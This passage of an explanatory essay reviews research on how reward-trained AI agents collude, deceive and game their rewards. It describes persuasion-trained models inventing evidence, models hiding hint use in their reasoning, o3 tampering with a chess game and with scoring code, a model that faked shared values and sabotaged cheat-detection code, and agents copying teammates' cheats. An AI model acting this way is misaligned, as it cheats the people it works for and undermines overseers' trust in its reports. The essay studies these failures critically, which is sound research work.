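Sometimes learners gain by cooperating in ways that harm others. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms whose pricing programs learned separately from their own profits. The programs could see previous prices but could not otherwise communicate. They learned to charge more than competing firms would, and usually gained 70–90% of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly. For example, if each firm would earn 100 under competition and 150 under a monopoly, each would earn 135 to 145.

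Programs that explore too little can get stuck at a high price without having learned to collude, so the researchers tested for collusion by forcing one program to cut its price and watching how the other responded. The rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high prices. This response makes undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels sustain themselves. But the market was simulated and the programs took a very long time to learn, so the experiment is weak evidence about how quickly collusion would develop among real firms.

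*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) tested whether having a lasting rival contributes to high prices, and found that it did in all 20 paired runs. When the rival was visible, however, the difference was no longer clear by the end of training, so much of the effect was to make prices rise sooner. The test of whether lasting rivals punished price cuts more strongly was inconclusive. The paper therefore describes its results as supporting "a narrower claim than 'collusion'".

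### Competing for an audience

Customers can be harmed even when sellers don't cooperate. If two sellers compete for one sale, the contest between them is zero-sum, but a lie that wins the sale harms the customer. A reward for making the sale does not reflect that harm.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over audiences with sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model simulated twenty people, who chose the message they preferred, and the first model learned to imitate the winning message. In a variant of the method, it also learned to predict the audience's reasons. Because both messages came from the same model, this was close to one round of self-play, but the model did not compete repeatedly against improved versions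 of itself.

The training worked modestly. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. Many kinds of misleading or harmful content also became more common, although the instructions told the models to remain truthful. The table gives the percentage of messages that a separate language model judged misleading before and after training with the audience's reasons. The last column gives the relative change when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, income and other demographic details:

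| Misleading content | Model | Before | After | Relative change | Change with second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% | +6% |
| Sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% | +8% |
| Elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% | +2% |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | +77% |
| Social media | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% | −3% |

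Llama's 14% increase in misleading sales pitches amounts to about three more in a test set of 1,024. Qwen's increase on social media is larger, at about 32 more posts, but Llama became more accurate on the same task. El and Zou conclude that populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increase fairly reliably, while the other effects depend on the audience.

The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. The version of Qwen that produced 22.3% more disinformation gained only 2.4 percentage points in vote share. The experiment supports the claim that training on audience choices can make a model less honest, but it doesn't show that a given gain in success always comes with the same loss of honesty.

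Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They had language models act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror. Its reward was the increase in the juror's reported probability of conviction, plus a small amount for following the required format. With a sceptical juror, the smaller of the two main models achieved an increase of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

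Apart from a formatting reward, the training rewarded only outcomes, but it was not self-play because the juror was a separate model that did not learn. The fixed evidence makes invented claims easier to identify than in an open-ended sales pitch. The same model acted as the juror and judged which claims were false, so its errors could have affected both measurements.

Honest methods could persuade the juror too. Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 arguments, allowing for differences between cases and prompts, and found that logical appeals, misrepresentation and invented evidence were all associated with greater persuasion. The reward did not distinguish between these methods, so training could reinforce whichever successful ones the model found easiest. Not every invention was a deliberate lie, since models sometimes accepted their own invented claims as true when the researchers asked about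 them. Further training made the models worse at spotting the same false claims.

Not every experiment finds that such training increases deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 updates of online reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues used 100 updates and a different task, so the two results are compatible, but they suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up.

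Wei and colleagues also tried to stop the models from making things up. Training models to recognise false claims did not reliably make their arguments more honest, because a model that recognises a falsehood can still be rewarded for using it. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples to imitate, and a penalty for misleading arguments. The penalty made the reward reflect the juror's interest in accurate evidence, whereas before it had depended almost entirely on winning the case.

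## Language models trained on results alone

Games and checkable problems give language models a reward that is harder to win by persuasion, because an invented fact can sway a simulated juror but not a program that checks for three in a row or compares an answer with a known solution. The reward depends only on the final move or answer, which is a small part of what the model writes, but training also changes the reasoning that comes before it.

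### One score for a whole response

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When trained on results alone, it usually writes its reasoning first and then puts its answer in a marked place. A program checks only the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is a form of policy gradient, so a good result makes every token in the response more probable, including those in the reasoning.

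A popular version, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and scores each response against the others:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where r is the response's reward and A is the weight that training gives to each of its tokens. Suppose two of eight responses are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token in the two right responses gets a weight of +1.73 and every token in the others gets −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

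Suppose that one of the two right responses contains two mistakes that cancel out. Its faulty steps get the same +1.73 as the sound steps in the other response. Over many questions, a faulty method will usually fail more often than a sound one, so training tends to remove faults that lead to wrong answers. It doesn't systematically remove faults that leave the answer unchanged, such as reasoning that nobody else can follow, or a program that passes every test but fails on an input nobody tested.

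Small choices in the training method can also affect how long responses are. GRPO divides each response's adjustment by the response's length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much per token as a wrong answer of 100. *SPIRAL* leaves out this division to avoid favouring length for its own sake.

### Self-play on three small games

Self-play helps with the problem of questions a model always gets right or always gets wrong, because a copy of the model is an opponent of about the right strength. During training, the model in *SPIRAL* won 50% to 53% of its games against a version of itself from 16 updates earlier.

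The model played noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker and a trading game. In Kuhn Poker, each player gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, and they bet on whose is higher. In the trading game, two players exchange five resources that they value differently. The same model played both seats, with a prompt indicating which seat it had, and the only reward was +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game.

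The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. These are the average scores in per cent:

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
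| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have had little training in following instructions. The other two had already received further training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of the larger gains therefore probably come from learning to work through a question and finish with an answer, which other kinds of training also teach. Self-play on games alone did no better than reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone, which brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0. The model reached 47.9 when self-play followed the mathematics training.

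Poker's benefit to mathematics is surprising, and the researchers explain it by proposing that the games teach habits of reasoning. For example, a player who holds the jack and faces a bet can write out both cases and see that calling is certain to lose two chips while folding loses one, so folding is better. In texts from late in training, a language model used as a classifier identified this case-by-case layout in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Explicit calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the mathematics solutions. These frequencies fit the explanation, but they do not establish that habits from poker raised the mathematics scores.

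The opponent mattered as much as the reward. A copy of the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%. But after this kind of training on Kuhn Poker, its benchmark average was 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's, while self-play on the same game raised the average to 43.4. The researchers think the copy trained against Gemini had learned to exploit that one opponent's weaknesses.

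Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *MARSHAL*. A model they trained on Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert kept most of its skill at that game but scored zero in all five other games they tested.

Their own method uses self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi, so the model learns to cooperate as well as compete. The method also credits each turn only with rewards earned on that turn or later. If a Hanabi team plays a card correctly on the first and third of three turns, earning a point each time, the turns get credit for 2, 1 and 1 points, minus the average for that player's seat. If every turn got the whole game's total, the second turn would get credit for the card played on the first.

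These rewards depend on more than the outcome. Players score Hanabi points during the game, a reply in the wrong format loses 10 points and ends the game, and short replies earn a bonus. With this bonus, the designers rewarded the reasoning text, though only for its length. By the paper's formula, a reply of 11 tokens earns 0.5 points and one of 2,048 tokens earns nothing. A player who won noughts and crosses in four very short turns would earn as much for brevity as for the win, which is worth 2 points.

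Training on all three games raised the average score of the starting model, Qwen3-4B, from 60.7 to 62.8 on seven benchmarks. A model trained with the method in *SPIRAL* scored 63.8. The newer method scored higher than *SPIRAL*'s when several copies of the model worked together. When the copies debated the answer, the average rose from 72.5 to 76.0, compared with 73.4 for *SPIRAL*'s method. When they cooperated, it rose from 79.1 to 82.2, compared with 80.1. The largest single gain was 10 points on the AIME mathematics competition, or three more correct answers out of 30.

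### Who writes the reward

In GameSmith, one language model writes new games for another to learn from. GameSmith began with the three games from *SPIRAL* and added 26 more. Li and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Qwen3-4B-Base by average score across 13 benchmarks. These scores cannot be compared with the ones above because the benchmarks differ.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
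|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating a larger model's moves, with the reasoning removed | 28.8 |
| Imitating its play on the three original games | 60.6 |
| Imitating its solutions to problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitating its play on GameSmith's games | 62.5 |
| The same, then self-play with the baselines from the earlier work | 62.7 |
| The same, then self-play with GameSmith's baselines | 64.9 |

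The score of 28.8 suggests that any transfer to other problems comes from the reasoning, not the moves. The score may exaggerate this difference, since a model that has learned to answer immediately will probably do the same on the benchmarks, and that alone would lower its score.

The last two rows differ in how they estimate the expected result of a game. GameSmith has hundreds of variants, and training visits each only a few times. The average of past results for one variant is therefore unreliable, so GameSmith's baseline also uses results from related variants. On the other three models, self-play with this baseline added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. On one of them, Mistral-Nemo, imitating solutions to ordinary problems scored 5.8 points higher than imitating games.

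Li and colleagues use GPT-5 to write the games but do not let it write or change the code that assigns rewards. This guards against mistakes rather than cheating, since GPT-5 is not the model being trained and would gain nothing by cheating. If each game came with its own reward code, an error could give both players a point or show one player the other's cards, and training would continue anyway. With fixed code, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and hidden information reaches only the player who should have it.

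The fixed code still relies on the new game's code to determine who has won. Li and colleagues planted 30 defects in the three original games to check whether their tests would detect errors in that result. Some defects reversed the winner throughout a game. All the mechanical tests still passed, because rewards added up to zero, illegal moves incurred a penalty and every game ended. Only the comparison with a second, independently written version of the game revealed the error. A model trained on such a game would have learned to lose, like Samuel's draughts program with the sign of its piece count reversed.

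Together, the tests caught all 30 defects. They would miss an error that both versions shared, for instance if two models misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

An earlier failure occurred even though the verdicts were correct. In one trading game, every available swap made at least one player worse off. Random players traded anyway, so the game looked normal in the first tests. Players who tried to maximise their own score never traded, so every game was a draw. The reward was therefore always the same, and a model could learn nothing from it. Li and colleagues now also test each game with players that pursue their own score.

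### Models that set their own problems

Some systems let the model choose what it trains on. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model alternates between setting programming problems and solving them. Depending on the problem, the solver predicts a short program's output from a given input, finds an input that would make the program produce a given output, or writes the program from some of its inputs and outputs.

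The model invents the programs, but Python runs them, so the correct answers don't depend on the model's judgment. In the third kind of problem, a solver could write a program that just lists the examples it has seen, so Zhao and colleagues show it only half the examples and test its program on the rest.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The problem-setter's reward depends on s, the fraction of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

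reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

If the solver makes eight attempts at a problem and succeeds four times, the setter earns 0.5. If it succeeds seven times, the setter earns 0.125. A problem that it never solves earns nothing, which removes the incentive to set impossible ones. The reward is highest for problems that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty. One success in eight earns the setter 0.875, even if that success was a lucky guess.

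The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average of coding and mathematics scores from 39.8 to 46.8. It raised the average of a code-specialised version from 40.2 to 50.4, above the 48.6 of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. The first model still reached 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, so learning to set good problems accounted for little of its gain.

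Zhao and colleagues also noticed, unexpectedly, that a version based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote alarming reasoning. In the example they print, which they call an "uh-oh moment", it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A setter that is rewarded more when the solver fails might well come to describe its task as outsmarting someone, but they do not establish a cause. They also do not report how often such text appeared or whether any harmful behaviour accompanied it. Since the reward never depended on the reasoning, the sentence is weak evidence about what the model would do, but it does show that a reward for right answers does not prevent a model from writing such things.

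R-Zero also trains a questioner and a solver against each other, but it treats the solver's most common answer as correct instead of using a program to work out the right one. If the solver answers a question ten times, giving the same wrong answer six times and the right answer four times, training reinforces the wrong answer and discourages the right one. This becomes more likely as the questioner gets better at finding hard questions. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of R-Zero's own labels fell from 79% to 63%, and that of a similar system for images, VisPlay, fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

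The reward in R-Zero is a proxy for correctness, and training makes the proxy worse. A solver can raise its reward by giving the same answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. Absolute Zero avoids this because Python's answer does not depend on how many of the solver's attempts agree. However, its method works only for problems that a program can check.

### Why winning was not enough for a safe model

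In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both an attacker, which tries to elicit a harmful response, and a defender, which tries not to give one. Other models judge the result. If the defender only had to give a harmless response to win, it could win every time by refusing every request.

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of an idealised version of the game, the defender answers every request with a response that the judge rates as safe. Their proof assumes that a plain refusal counts as safe, so a useless defender that refuses everything would also meet this standard.

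The attacker therefore disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and the defender loses points for refusing a harmless one. While rewriting a harmless request, the attacker might turn it into a harmful one, and the defender would then see too few harmless requests to learn to tell the two apart. So the attacker also earns points for preserving the original intent. Both players earn a further reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from their reply.

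Even with all of these, training could make ordinary conversation worse, because nothing in the game depended on it. Liu and colleagues dealt with this outside the game by mixing in examples of good responses for the model to imitate.

### What happens to the reasoning

A language model trained on results alone can stop writing out its reasoning. *SPIRAL* uses a separate baseline for each seat in each game. When the researchers removed these baselines, the text before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and the model wrote little more than "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

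The researchers attribute the collapse to noise in the adjustments, which the baselines had limited. Noise could have this effect because nothing in the reward countered it. A player can choose a sensible bet in a three-card game without two pages of reasoning. The researchers cared far more about the reasoning than the poker, but only the poker earned reward. Restoring the baselines prevented the collapse, although the model still received no direct reward for reasoning.

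Training on results tends to produce more reasoning where reasoning helps to get the right answer. In *Absolute Zero*, responses grew longest on problems where the model had to find an input that gave a specified output, because it learned to try one input after another until the output matched. It also began to write step-by-step plans as comments in its programs without being asked to.

Text that is useful to the model may still be hard for a person to read. The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for the required format, without first giving it examples of good reasoning. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward did not penalize either problem. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added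 a reward for keeping to one language and reported that this slightly lowered performance.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). When they trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right, its solutions became harder for people to check. To counter this, they rewarded solutions that were both correct and convincing to a smaller model, while a rival learned to write convincing wrong ones.

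Readable reasoning can also be inaccurate about how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Training on results at first made the model more likely to mention the hint, but the improvement levelled off when the model was still leaving out most of the hints it used. They then built six training environments that rewarded the answer given by the hint, even when it was wrong. The model learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

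That experiment is better evidence than the alarming sentence from Llama because it compares what the model wrote with what determined its answer. The reward depended only on the answer, so a response that admitted to using the hint received the same reward as one that gave a different justification.

### Hidden scores in text gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted a set of small grid games built in 2017 to measure how far a reward departs from what the designer wants. They present each grid as text and let a language model choose the moves. In some of the games, the agent earns an observed reward while a hidden score records how well it does what the designer intended.

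In one game, Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden square. The observed reward penalises this only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score penalises it every time. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score.

All four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so this result does not show models misbehaving only when unsupervised. The prompts described the grid and the possible moves but left out the goal, the rewards and the safety rules, so the models had no instruction to avoid the square. The gap between the two scores measures what the observed reward did not penalise.

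Çağatan and Zhao doubt that missing instructions explain the failures. They tested this in a different game, a simplified boat race in which the agent is meant to complete laps. Telling one version of Qwen3-235B to do so raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. Another version, which reasons at length before it moves, scored 48.42 without being told the goal. Instructions evidently helped a good deal but did not close the gap between the two versions.

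Good scores can also be misleading. In a game that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, the same reasoning model got a high hidden score, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the off-switch square for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models did badly on both measures and showed no comparable gap. After training on Absent Supervisor, the largest reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score. Two of the three runs with the next largest each reached about 25 and 10 on the same measures. Training improved the intended behaviour in these runs but also opened a gap of about 15 points.

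Results were worse in the boat race, where the two largest models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which gave a small reward each time they crossed it in the right direction. They earned about 22 on the observed reward and about 0 on the hidden score. Completing laps would have earned a hidden score of around 50. The same method worked well at every model size in a game where the reward matched the designer's aim and the layout changed after training.

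The models found the local reward so quickly that they never tried a full lap, so training could not reinforce one. Giving credit step by step did not help on the games where Çağatan and Zhao tried it. A prompt that urged the model to explore delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Rewarding more varied output either made no difference to the shortcuts or, at a higher setting, made the model write nonsense.

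None of these experiments used self-play, and their rewards did not depend only on outcomes. The arrows gave rewards during the race, as the reappearing targets did in CoastRunners, and other games subtracted a point for every step. In one of those games, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they misidentified it as the goal and because failing quickly lost fewer points than searching for a long time. Earlier learners whose rewards were always negative had the same reason to end an episode early.

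Rewarding only completed laps would have made the back-and-forth movement worthless but, as in CoastRunners, the models might rarely have received any reward to learn from. In Absent Supervisor, rewarding only reaching the goal would have made matters worse by removing the one penalty that sometimes applied to the shortcut. The designer would have to penalize the agent every time it entered the forbidden square, whether or not the supervisor was present.

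## Agents that can act outside the game

AlphaZero can only make legal chess moves, so when it is losing it cannot put its captured queen back on the board. Developers also use language models as agents, which can run commands on a computer and read and change its files. When an agent plays chess this way, the position may be stored as a line of text in a file, and the agent may be able to edit that line.

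A reward for winning is the same whether the agent reached the winning position by playing or by editing the file that stores the position. Suppose an agent would always lose by playing fairly but would win 60% of the time by editing the file. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected reward is −1 for playing fairly and +0.2 for editing. Training on that reward would reinforce editing if the agent ever tried it.

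Most of the evidence about agents that can act outside the game comes from tests of finished models, which receive no reward for what they do in the test. A model that cheats in a test may have learned to cheat from rewards during training, or it may be taking its instructions literally or copying something it has just read. These explanations are easier to tell apart if we know what the developers rewarded and whether anyone tested the effect of changing the reward.

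### A chess game the models could not win

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine too strong for them. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports figures from a revised version of the study. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won by normal play. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, attempted to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs.

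Both are reasoning models, which learn to write out their reasoning at length before they answer or act. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 also tampered with the game by default. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried similar tampering only after an explicit hint that normal play would not work.

One criticism of the study is that its instructions invited cheating. The prompt told the models to win, but they had no legitimate way to do it, so they had to choose between playing honestly and following the prompt. A model might also have assumed that the task was to find a way around the rules.

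*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted the chess game and three other scenarios, and found that models were quite sensitive to how the prompt was phrased. But o3 cheated far more than the other four models in the comparison, often after being told not to.

In *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, Gerson and Aditya tested the criticism more directly by giving models a legitimate way to win. One game was noughts and crosses on a 6×6 board, with four in a row to win. The model earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a loss or draw. Its opponent played perfectly, but the model could buy hints that gave the best next move. The researchers varied the price of a hint, ran each model 20 times at each price, and recorded whether it first bought a hint or tried to cheat. They did the same with chess.

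Winning with one hint that deducts 3 points leaves a model with 7, while a successful cheat earns 10 whatever the hint penalty. A model that maximized only points and predicted with certainty that its cheat would work would therefore never take a hint. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro did take hints when the penalty was small, and cheated more as it rose. At a penalty of 11 points, where winning with a hint is worth no more than losing, they almost never took one. They behaved as if they preferred not to cheat but would do so for enough points.

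This counts against the idea that the models cheat only when they have no alternative. It does not fully answer the criticism, because the prompt still told them to set a record by scoring as high as they could. Of the three models, GPT-5 was the least inclined to cheat and Gemini 3 Pro the most. Less capable models did not respond to the price in this way, and often bought a hint even when it cost as much as losing.

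Gerson and Aditya also took four of o3's games and replayed them many times from just before and just after each action. In the games where o3 cheated, an early attempt to read the opponent's code made later cheating more likely, even though the attempt failed and o3 learned nothing from it. The researchers could not explain this, and GPT-5 did not show the same effect.

None of these experiments involved self-play, because the opponent was a separate program and the models did not learn from the games. The experiments also did not vary how the models were trained, so the link to result-based rewards is an inference. It rests partly on the difference in behavior between reasoning models, which developers train heavily on checkable answers, and other models. This is weak evidence because reasoning models are also better at working out how to cheat.

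*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesises that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking in language models. It cites earlier work in which reasoning about the grader became more common during an o3 training run. Following one model through training avoids the problem of comparing different models, but it cannot show what would have happened with another reward.

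### Cheating on software tasks

METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI systems, found similar behaviour in tasks that were not games. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests in which o3 wrote software that another program scored. When asked for a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer already stored by the scorer, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time. In another case, o3 changed how the computer tested whether two answers were equal, so that any answer counted as correct.

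How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try, but the tasks may also have been harder.

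These rates are probably too low. METR compared its two cheat-detection methods on another model's runs, and each missed cases that the other caught.

The boat in CoastRunners had no information about what its designers wanted beyond the score, but o3 could often say what the user wanted and that its own plan went against it. After o3 produced its plan for the timing task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user intended.

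Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the AI safety research institute MIRI, reproduces METR's figures for one task. o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The instruction did not help, though the difference is too small to show clearly that it made things worse. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

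METR concedes that a model might treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. The model could also have recognised that the scientific story was contrived. METR paid human participants according to their scores, which gave them a similar temptation, but it knows of only one case of a person cheating the way the models did. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

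METR acknowledges that the link to training is again an inference. o3 received no reward for its score on these tests, so METR takes its behaviour as evidence that it had learned to cheat for reward on similar tasks in training. On a task based on programming contests, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from its environment, although no answers were there. It may have done this because the same approach had earned it rewards before, but it may also have misinterpreted the task.

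### Rewarding the cheat during training

Testing the link requires control over training, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on automatic tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used in training, choosing tasks where those cheats would work. A program that fooled the tests earned the same reward as one that solved the problem.

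The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also started to misbehave in ways that had never earned it a reward. It cooperated with malicious users, and in about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

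Standard safety training did not fully solve the problem. After the researchers rewarded good behaviour in ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved on tasks where it acted as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

When a single line in the training prompt said that cheating was allowed, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. The researchers call this inoculation prompting. They suggest that the text used to train a model before reinforcement learning links cheating with other bad behaviour, so a model that learns to cheat against its developers' wishes becomes more likely to misbehave in other ways. Permitting the cheat in the prompt would remove that association.

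The reward was the same with and without the extra line, so what a language model learns from a reward for results depends on both the reward and how the model interprets the behaviour that earned it. This does not apply to AlphaZero, because its training included no text about cheating.

This experiment is much better evidence of a causal link than the tests of finished models, because the researchers controlled the training. But they taught the model how to cheat and selected tasks where cheating worked, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training has the same effect. It also did not use self-play.

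EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get reinforcement learning to produce cheating on these problems. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to the next. In separate experiments where models learned from examples, GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

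*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models which learned to imitate fairly harmless cheats went on to use cheats that required serious harm and evading oversight. These models learned from examples and were not rewarded for results, so reinforcement learning may be one way for a model to pick up the habit of cheating but may not be necessary for the habit to spread. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic published another study in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

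The remedies need testing in varied situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misconduct, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A model could then pass every test that lacks those triggers.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent may also cheat because it has seen another agent do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed the design and analysis of each before running it. The agents were released models whose parameters did not change, so differences between conditions came from what they read rather than from their training.

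Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated in the first round, when the file that would later show their teammates' work was still empty, so they had no example to copy. But the team instructions included an extra sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when it was removed from the team instructions.

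The first cheats thus came mainly from telling agents how their work would be judged, not from putting them in a team. The sentence about judging made clear that the check would not distinguish a cheat from a real solution. It did not permit cheating, and the instructions still prohibited it.

Once the shared file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison could exaggerate the effect of the example, since some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would produce both more cheats to see and more agents who cheat. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by planting the cheats. These are the rates for three OpenAI models:

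| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid points out that how the models rank may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

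An accepted cheat seems to influence agents both by signalling permission and by showing them how to pass an otherwise impossible test. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the copying rate fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. That rate is still high for a cheat that had been punished. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

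Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty file. When the new problem came in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). The effect therefore seems to depend largely on the cheat remaining in the agent's context.

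Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings helped most when the cheat had not yet been accepted. In one experiment without labels, a message from an honest agent reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. In another, after the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

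Many copies of one model worked together in these teams, but this differs from self-play because nothing that happened in the teams changed the model. The experiments did not vary the reward used in training, so they show what can trigger cheating in a trained model but not how the model became so susceptible to those triggers. About four-fifths of the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna, and many of the results come from that model alone.

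### The break-in at Hugging Face

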